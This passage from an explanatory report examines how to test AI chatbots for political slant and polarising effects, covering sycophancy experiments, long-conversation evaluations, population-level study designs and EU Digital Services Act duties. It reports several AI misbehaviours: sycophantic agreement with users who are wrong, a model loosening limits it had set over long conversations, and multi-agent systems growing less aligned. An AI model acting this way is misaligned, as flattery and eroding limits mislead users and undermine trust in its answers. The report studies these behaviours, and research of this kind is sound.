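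| Chatbot | Average lean | Average distance from the centre | Difference between the two groups' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans left for everyone | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Leans towards each user's own side | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Leans left or right at random | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average lean is zero for both the chatbot that could push people apart and the one that makes harmless random errors. A scale that ignores direction, such as OpenAI's scale from 0 to 1, prevents the leans from cancelling out but makes all three chatbots look the same. To identify the personalised slant, the tester has to compare the answers the two groups get.

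Anthropic's pairs compare how a model treats two sides, but they test whether the treatment is equally good. A chatbot that gives a Democrat and a Republican equally detailed and well-argued cases for their own side should score well. That result is right if both asked for a persuasive essay, but wrong if both asked a neutral question, because flattering them equally could still push their views further apart.

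The separate measure of opposing perspectives offers some protection. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its responses and Llama 4 did so in 31%. These figures are hard to interpret because many of the requests were for only one side of the argument.

Averaging over topics can also hide a slant. A chatbot that was perfectly even-handed on 149 topics and completely one-sided on immigration would score 149 ÷ 150, or 99.3%. But if a third of voters' political questions were about immigration, a third of the answers would be one-sided. Anthropic notes that its test weights every pair equally, and that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics that matter most to the public at the time.

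### Accounts with no history

Suppose a chatbot has saved a note that a user is a farmer who dislikes environmental rules. When the farmer asks about a proposed clean-water law, the chatbot begins its answer with the cost to farms and mentions the health benefits near the end. A tester who asks the same question from a new account gets an answer that gives both equal space, and so records a balanced answer that the farmer never saw.

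Text added to a model's input can change its behaviour a great deal. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, 5.3% of its responses were potentially harmful, compared with 0.5% with the claude.ai system prompt. A company writes its system prompt partly to improve safety, so a user's saved notes wouldn't have the same effect. But the notes are also part of the model's input, so a test without them differs from what the user gets. In the Princeton audit, which used people's own accounts, memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's party.

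### Conversations that end too soon

Anthropic's even-handedness test covers only one response to one short request, which Anthropic lists as a limitation. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that immigrants cause most crime, and the chatbot replies with evidence against this. When the user objects, the chatbot concedes that official statistics are incomplete. After ten more objections, it is helping to list reasons to distrust the statistics, but a test of only its first reply would give it full marks.

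Chatbots seem to have more trouble in long conversations. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm, but behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer simulated conversations, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised the second figure to 94%. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, because the longer conversations were marked differently and used deliberate tactics to draw out bad responses. But Anthropic's reviewers also saw the model sometimes loosen limits it had already set, in a review of conversations on many subjects.

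The AI company Vetto tested political neutrality in longer conversations, of 26 to 30 messages, with a model playing the user. Across 54 scenarios, Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Fable 5 55%, GPT-5.5 34% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. These figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Vetto designed its conversations to put pressure on the models and judged them by 11 criteria of its own. But they suggest that a high score on single requests is a poor guide to how neutral a chatbot will be when someone keeps arguing with it.

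Even a 30-message test covers only one conversation, whereas a regular user may discuss politics with a chatbot for years. In that time their opinions may change, which will also change the questions they ask.

### Users who reward agreement

Unlike simulated conversations, user ratings come from real people, but those people can give high ratings to the behaviour a test should catch. For example, a user who believes a false rumour may rate a chatbot that confirms it higher than one that corrects it.

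Naveed and Fain measured how far accuracy and approval diverge. They compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be gently supportive, or to agree with users even when they were wrong. In the factual test with repeated challenges, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9% and the most agreeable one scored 8.7%.

The researchers then had 200 people talk with one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Participants found the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. They also trusted it less than the ordinary version. A company that chose among these models by user satisfaction would reject the most accurate one.

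The ordinary model was already sycophantic, and making it more so did not significantly raise its ratings. So the study doesn't suggest that seeking approval would lead a company to keep making its model more flattering. The choice of version also didn't significantly affect how often participants changed their opinions, though confidence was more likely to fall among people who talked to the accurate version than among those who used the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small effect on opinions.

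### Nothing to compare with

A slant score measures how far an answer is from some standard of balance, but not what the user would have read otherwise. Suppose a chatbot's answers lean 1 point to the left, and a user asks it about the news instead of visiting a website that leans 2 points to the left. The chatbot fails a test of neutrality but makes this user's news more balanced. Another user might stop discussing politics with a brother-in-law who always disagrees and ask a neutral chatbot instead. This user now hears fewer objections to their own views, even though the chatbot passes the test.

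The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment would have failed a strict test of sycophancy, yet it narrowed disagreement compared with no AI.

Individual-level tests also miss spillovers, which are effects on people who did not use the system. If a chatbot helps a trade union official write a slightly more hostile newsletter that 5,000 members read, the test covers only the conversation with the official, who was satisfied. It does not measure the effect on the members, even if their opinions change more than the official's.

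### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed a framework that includes these missing effects. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, divided evaluation into three layers:

- **Capability:** what the system and its technical parts do, including any errors or biases in its output.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use the system, which depends on who they are, what they want and how the product presents its answers.
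- **Systemic impact:** what happens to society and its institutions when many people use it.

Their main example is misinformation. A capability test can show how often a model makes false statements. To find out whether these statements mislead anyone, the tester has to study users, because the answer depends partly on whether the product labels AI-written text clearly. Any damage to public knowledge also depends on factors outside the product, such as whether a country has fact-checking institutions that people trust.

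The same division applies to personalised slant. A capability test compares the answers that a Democrat and a Republican get about tariffs. A human interaction study measures whether those answers change their opinions. A systemic impact study examines whether millions of such answers have moved the two parties' voters further apart.

The framework draws on safety engineering. Engineers once assessed a system by checking how each part might fail and adding up the results. Weidinger and colleagues say this approach came from industries that handle hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions and doesn't suit systems where people and software interact freely. They describe capability tests as the main approach to AI safety evaluation in 2023 and consider them necessary but insufficient.

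Researchers can work on the three layers in any order or all at once, and a finding in one may point to a problem in another. For example, if users of different backgrounds get answers of different quality, this may be an early sign of unequal effects on whole groups. The layers also overlap. When a tester tries to provoke a bad response, the result shows what the model can do, and the tester's experience shows how much effort a malicious user would need.

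### When every chatbot behaves well

The framework leaves open whether a system could do well on the first two layers and still cause harm on the third. Großmann's November 2026 paper argues that individually aligned systems can produce bad results together, which implies that this is possible. The paper adds that even a well-behaved group of AI systems may have bad effects once it interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives.

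Suppose volunteers for both parties in an election ask chatbots to write leaflets that criticise the other side's record accurately and forcefully. Each request is legitimate, and the chatbots help both parties equally well, so they would do well on a test of even-handedness. But leaflets are now so easy to write that voters receive ten times as many attacks as before. If reading them makes people dislike the other party more, affective polarisation will rise even though none of the chatbots' responses was slanted, sycophantic or false.

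Großmann cites a study by Shen and co-authors in which organisations of several AI agents became better at achieving their goals but less aligned. The study supports the general point but is weak evidence about voters. The argument shows that this kind of harm is possible, but does not establish that it is common.

Großmann argues that developers shouldn't try to avoid the problem by redefining alignment so that any chatbot whose use harms society counts as misaligned. People could then blame any bad outcome on misalignment after the fact without being able to test for it beforehand. Großmann compares judging chatbots to negligence law, which judges people by what they could have known when they acted. On this view, a rise in polarisation wouldn't prove that a chatbot had misbehaved or that its developer had tested it badly.

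The paper also points out that AI systems may change the values by which people later judge them, which it calls "performative target shift". Suppose testers define a neutral answer on gun control as one halfway between the average views of the two parties. If a left-leaning chatbot gradually moves both averages to the left, the halfway point will move too, and the chatbot will seem more neutral each year even if its answers never change. Keeping the original standard would reveal this, but testers have good reasons to update their standards as political debates change.

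### Whether better tests would be enough

Developers can reply that most of these gaps come from poor test coverage and that they could fill them without studying a whole society. To check whether Democrats and Republicans get different answers, for example, testers can send the same question once as a Democrat and once as a Republican and compare the results.

Wang and colleagues asked models the same questions under four conditions: with no information about the user, with a profile, with remembered conversations, and with both. Comparing the answers shows which kind of information changed them.

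They also tested whether personalisation hides useful options. They combined 100 requests for advice with 50 invented people, collected 20 answers for each combination, and worked out which options would be useful to each person. They could then check whether the models left out an option more often for people with a particular characteristic. For example, among users who could benefit from retraining, if answers omitted it for 50% of poorer users and 20% of the others, the difference would be 30 percentage points. Testers could do the same calculation for Democrats and Republicans.

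Some tests of sycophancy also compare a model's answers to people on opposite sides. Naveed and Fain used one that presents the same quarrel to the model from each person's point of view and measures how often the model tells both that they did nothing wrong.

A large test can also detect small leans. If scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the average of 1,350 independent answers has a margin of error of about 0.05 points, small enough to detect a shared lean of 0.1 points. In practice, the margin would be larger because answers on the same topic tend to lean the same way. But a test the size of Anthropic's could probably detect leans not much larger than 0.1 points if the grader recorded their size and direction.

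Developers already use information from several conversations in some safety tests. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence with and without a safeguard that combines warning signs from different conversations. Testing for political slant with and without memory would be no harder in principle, although using real people's accounts would require their consent.

| Gap | How a better test of one chatbot could help | What would remain |
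|---|---|---|
| Small leans | Record the size and direction of the lean over many answers | Leans too small for the sample to detect |
| Accounts with no history | Add profiles and memories, or use volunteers' accounts | Differences between the test accounts and those of ordinary users |
| Averages across users | Report results separately for each political group | Groups that nobody thought to compare |
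| Ratings that reward agreement | Measure accuracy as well as satisfaction | Questions with no correct answer |
| Short conversations | Simulate longer conversations over several sessions | How real users change over months or years |
| No comparison with life without the chatbot | It can't | The whole gap |
| Spillovers | Check the posts and speeches that the chatbot writes for others | Who reads them, and whether they change their minds |

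The reply therefore succeeds for the first four gaps and partly for the fifth. It fails for the last two because the missing information isn't in the chatbot's answers. In the earlier model of a social network, the same AI edits moved average opinion more than four times as far when people were easily influenced as when they were stubborn, although any test of the AI alone would have given the same result in both cases.

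Better tests would be valuable even if they can't predict the final effect. They are much cheaper than studies of large populations, and developers can run them before a release and fix any problems they find. If a thorough test found that a chatbot gave equally balanced answers to people with different politics, it would rule out personalised slant as a way for that chatbot to polarise them.

Passing every test in the table would not rule out homogenisation. A chatbot could pass them all while giving millions of people the same balanced answer, with the same three arguments on each side. Testers could measure how similar its answers are, but they would not learn from this whether its users had stopped thinking of other arguments. To find out, they would have to ask the users and compare them with people who had never used the chatbot.

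## How effects on a whole population can be measured

A population-level evaluation compares groups of people, or whole communities, with and without a system or one of its features. To find out whether a chatbot's memory polarises voters, for example, its developer could turn memory on for some users but not others, wait a year, and compare the two groups' opinions. Choosing the groups is difficult because people who have the feature talk to people who don't, and may change their opinions.

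### Choosing whom to compare

The cheapest approach is to study what a system shows people rather than what they come to think. Researchers can send the same questions from many volunteers' own accounts and compare the answers, as in the Princeton audit of ChatGPT. The usual alternative is to send questions to the model through code, but the Algorithms+Elections Project argues that this tests a substantially different product from the one people use.

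An audit can show that Democrats and Republicans get different answers, but not whether the answers change anyone's mind. Its results also depend on who volunteers. Someone who has told ChatGPT about an illness or an affair may not want to give researchers access to the account, and ChatGPT may personalise its answers to that person more than it does for most users.

To measure effects on opinion, a company can withhold a feature such as memory from a small random group of users, perhaps one in a hundred, for a year or more. This would show whether small effects accumulate or fade, which an experiment lasting a few weeks can't. But some users without memory may switch to a rival chatbot that has it, which would make the groups more alike. Comparing the groups also misses most spillovers, because they affect both groups. Suppose memory directly makes its users 3 points more hostile to the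 other party, and conversations with those users then make everyone 2 points more hostile. The groups will differ by 3 points, although hostility among people with memory has risen by 5.

A staggered release by region captures more of these spillovers. Suppose some regions get memory in January and others in July. Between those dates, the average gap between people's ratings of the two parties rises from 40 to 43 degrees in the first regions and from 41 to 42 in the others. The estimated effect of memory is 3 − 1, or 2 degrees. This estimate assumes that the gap would have changed by the same amount everywhere without memory, but a bitter election in one region could make that assumption false. Randomising the release order across many regions reduces this risk.

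Companies already release features in stages, but they rarely choose the order at random. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August 2026 (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). Comparing those markets with the rest of the world would mix the effect of the adverts with every other difference between the countries. A staggered release also leaves no region for comparison once every region has the feature, so it can't measure effects that take years to appear.

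The most complete design randomises whole communities. A company might give a memory feature to users in 50 of 100 towns, chosen at random. If users influence their neighbours and colleagues, the comparison between towns will include that influence. The company could also give the feature to 80% of users in some towns and 20% in others. If people who don't have it become more hostile in the 80% towns than in the 20% towns, the difference directly measures spillover from users who do.

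People have friends in other towns, so some influence will still reach the comparison group. A social network can reduce this by randomising clusters of users who mostly interact with one another. But national newspapers and politicians reach every town and cluster. If chatbots led politicians to campaign more aggressively, both groups would hear the same speeches, so comparing the groups would miss the effect.

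Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated how AI bias could spread through a network, and they call for a large study of real users on a platform to measure it.

### How many people it takes

An experiment's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and use a threshold that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. With two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

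n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d², or about 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.1 SD, slightly smaller than the effect of X's algorithm on political opinions, requires 15.7 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. An effect of 0.03 SD, about the size found in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, requires about 17,400. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

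Surveying people before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed, because most differences in their opinions already exist. Someone who rates the other party at 10 degrees beforehand will probably give it a low rating afterwards too, whichever group they are in. Adjusting for the first answer removes much of this variation. If the correlation between first and second answers is r, the required number is multiplied by 1 − r². With r at 0.8, this factor is 0.36, so a study that needed 1,570 people would need about 565. Stray and colleagues surveyed people at the start and compared changes, which helps explain how they could detect an effect of 0.027 SD with 9,386 participants.

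Randomising whole communities instead of individuals increases the number of people a study needs. People in the same town share employers, local news and often a voting history, so surveying another resident adds less information than surveying someone from elsewhere. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people surveyed in each community and ρ is the share of the total variation in answers that lies between communities. If m is 500 and ρ is only 0.01, the multiplier is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6.

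| Effect to detect | People per group | With an earlier survey (r = 0.8) | Randomising communities, 500 people surveyed in each (ρ = 0.01), no earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 1,570 | 565 | 9,400, in 19 communities |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,280 | 104,500, in 209 communities |

Surveying more people in the same towns soon stops helping. If the intraclass correlation (ρ) is 0.01 and there is no baseline survey, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes at least 16 towns per group, and detecting one of 0.03 SD takes at least 175, however many residents answer.

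Town averages also include people who never use the chatbot. If memory moved opinion by 0.1 SD among the 8% of adults who use chatbots for election information, and affected nobody else, the average would move by 0.008 SD. Detecting that would take about 245,000 people per group, and more because people in the same town tend to be similar. Researchers should therefore record, before the experiment starts, who uses the chatbot, and analyse users and non-users separately. This would also show whether effects spread to non-users.

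Dropout increases the required sample size further. In the Ranking Challenge, the last survey had 22% as many responses as the first. At that rate, a study that needed 17,400 people per group at the end would have to recruit about 78,000 per group. A large company has more than enough users, but it would still have to persuade them to answer questions about politics.

### What to record

No single number covers all the effects that personalised systems might have. A reasonable minimum would be:

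| What to record | Where it comes from | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Spread and clustering of opinions on several issues, with each party's average | Surveys | Issue polarisation, or everyone moving the same way |
| Gap between ratings of one's own party and the other | Surveys | Affective polarisation |
| Overlap between what different users see, and the share of opposing views | Company logs or browser extensions | Filter bubbles |
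| Political lean of answers to the same question, by the user's party | Audits through real accounts | Personalised slant |
| Variety of reasons people give for their opinions | Open survey questions | Homogenisation |

The Ranking Challenge shows that researchers can collect survey answers and records of feed activity together. Besides its three surveys, it put one question into participants' feeds each week, chosen at random from five. Its browser extension recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 84 million reactions to them. Researchers could therefore check whether a ranking had changed what people saw as well as their attitudes.

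Measuring more outcomes also produces more false alarms. If a feature has no effect on ten unrelated measures, at least one has a 40% chance of appearing statistically significant at the 5% level. Stray and colleagues partly addressed this by registering their ten main outcomes in advance, so they couldn't later present the most striking results as the ones they had been looking for.

### Privacy and consent

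A record of everything someone has read or asked a chatbot can reveal their health, religion and politics. In the Princeton audit, participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part. Software then removed sensitive information. This is a good safeguard, though it could bias the results if participants hid the most personalised passages.

A sample is also less typical when it includes only people who agree to take part. In the Ranking Challenge, where everyone gave informed consent, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 43% had a college degree. A company could include all kinds of users by withholding a feature at random, but many would not know they were in an experiment.

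Randomising towns makes individual consent impossible, because the experiment is meant to affect people who don't use the product. Withholding a new feature is easier to defend than adding something the researchers suspect is harmful, since people in the comparison towns carry on as before. Even then, the company ought to announce the study, let users opt out of having their data analysed, and have an independent ethics board review the plan. A public announcement could change how people answer the surveys, but if it is the same in every town, it should affect both groups' answers similarly.

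### When a developer tries to improve the score

A developer that can measure public opinion this precisely might be tempted to manage it. If a regulator graded chatbots on how little their users' opinions on taxes differed, the surest way to get a perfect score would be to bring every user to the same opinion. That would be a far greater intrusion than any slant researchers have found. A grade based on affective polarisation could encourage developers to make their chatbots play down real wrongdoing by politicians, because accurate news about it makes people like the other party less.

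One safeguard is to grade only the difference between people with and without a feature such as memory. If memory widens the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 2 degrees, the developer should find out why and remove that increase, but it would get no credit for reducing the gap further. This standard isn't perfectly neutral, because the comparison group still uses the same chatbot without memory, which may have its own slant. But it gives the developer a reason to undo its own influence rather than to decide how divided the country should be.

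It would also help if outside researchers ran the surveys and developers did not train models on the results. Some people will object that a company able to calm a dangerous conflict ought to do so. The Ranking Challenge did try to reduce polarisation, but its participants had agreed to take part, whereas a company that quietly did the same to millions of users would not have their permission.

### What European law requires

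Outsiders can run audits and browser-extension experiments, but only the company that runs a system can withhold a feature from randomly chosen users or release it town by town. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, puts some pressure on companies to study their effects on society.

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34, which Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025) reprints, requires these companies to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, take effective measures against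 them, and pay for an independent audit every year. The article doesn't mention polarisation or specify how to measure an effect on civic discourse, so a company can comply without running an experiment.

These duties will soon apply to ChatGPT, at least in part. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated it a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The decision rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Many conversations involve no web search, and it is unclear whether the duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine think they might, because companies must also assess risks from "related systems". This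 matters for polarisation because a chatbot can flatter someone's political views without searching the web.

No other stand-alone chatbot appears to have the same status. Citing a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the only other designated search engines are Google and Bing, and that the DSA has no category for AI services. A chatbot inside a designated platform is in a different position. For example, X's 2026 risk report discusses AI-made sexual images, but Scott and Jahangir (2026) note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that it mostly attributes them to AI tools elsewhere rather than to X's own Grok.

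The DSA also requires the largest services to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't profile the user. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling, so letting users switch it off might satisfy the rule. But ChatGPT would still adapt to whatever the user revealed within a conversation. With an off switch, researchers can run experiments without the company's help by randomly assigning some volunteers to use it.

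### Access to companies' data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. They can ask a company directly for data that is already public, such as posts. For internal data, they need approval as "vetted researchers".

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how vetting works. Applicants must disclose their funding and show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. If the regulator in the country where the company is established approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes, but can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds. For sensitive data, the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure system.

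The regulation's examples of available data include much of what a population-level study needs: records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which companies try a feature on some users first. Companies should also supply records of changes to their systems, which would show researchers if an algorithm changed during a study, as Facebook's did in 2020. Regulators can require a company to explain how it designs and tests its algorithms, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

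Researchers are beginning to use these powers. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. But *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) warns that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder research. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out.

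More basically, Article 40 gives access only to data that already exists. If a company tested memory on a random group but recorded only how often people returned, researchers could get those figures but would learn nothing about polarisation. They can't use Article 40 to make the company run a better experiment.

It is also uncertain whether a small political slant breaks any European rule. Tsirtsis and colleagues think that AI tools which shift the meaning of users' posts could harm civic discourse, but that judges might not treat this as a systemic risk unless research proves the effect. The EU's AI Act is unlikely to address the problem, because it classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence votes, and an ordinary writing assistant isn't. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could help researchers gather the missing evidence, because it lets them request data to detect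 a risk without first proving that the risk exists.

### Whether regulators have usable indicators

Companies' own risk reports currently give regulators little information for measuring effects on a whole population. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), an analysis by two civil-society groups, examined the reports that seven large services published in late 2025. These reports listed many steps to protect elections, but included no baseline figures, no measurements of polarisation or of the variety of views people saw, and no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The companies mostly blamed "bad actors" such as foreign propagandists and wrote little about their own ranking systems. The first joint report by the Commission and national regulators did not set a standard for the companies to meet.

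Scott and Jahangir found that the 2026 reports published so far focus mainly on child safety, and that companies now discuss generative AI across many kinds of harm. Google, for example, added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

Opariuc-Dan and colleagues argued in April 2026 that researchers are partly responsible for this gap, because they rarely turn findings about filter bubbles into indicators that a regulator could use. They want companies to track patterns of exposure, such as whether a user keeps getting the same few sources, as well as counting harmful posts. An audit would check whether a change to the ranking had helped the users most at risk. They offer their questionnaire, the Bubblemetrix Index, as an inexpensive way to find those users. In a survey of 451 Romanian Facebook users, the largest group were younger people who knew that an algorithm chose their posts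 but still reported strong confirmation bias, a preference for what fits their existing beliefs.

The case for tracking exposure is stronger than the case for the questionnaire. Only 6.8% of the people who opened the survey finished it, and the researchers had to drop a set of questions about echo chambers because the answers were inconsistent. The remaining questions cover users' impressions, such as whether opinions in the feed reinforce their beliefs. Such impressions can be badly wrong, as they were in the news experiment by Liu and colleagues, so a company's logs would be a much better source.

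Regulators can already choose from several established measures, including the feeling thermometer, the overlap between users' feeds and the share of opposing sources. They lack an agreed list of measures and, most importantly, results for comparable people with and without a feature. The Commission could ask companies to include such comparisons in their risk reports, starting with the experiments the companies already run.

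No US federal law appears to require companies to assess their effects on public debate or to share internal data with researchers. American studies have instead relied on a company's cooperation, as in Meta's 2020 project, or on volunteers who install browser extensions. The European rules are of limited help because they give vetted researchers access to data only for studying risks within the EU.
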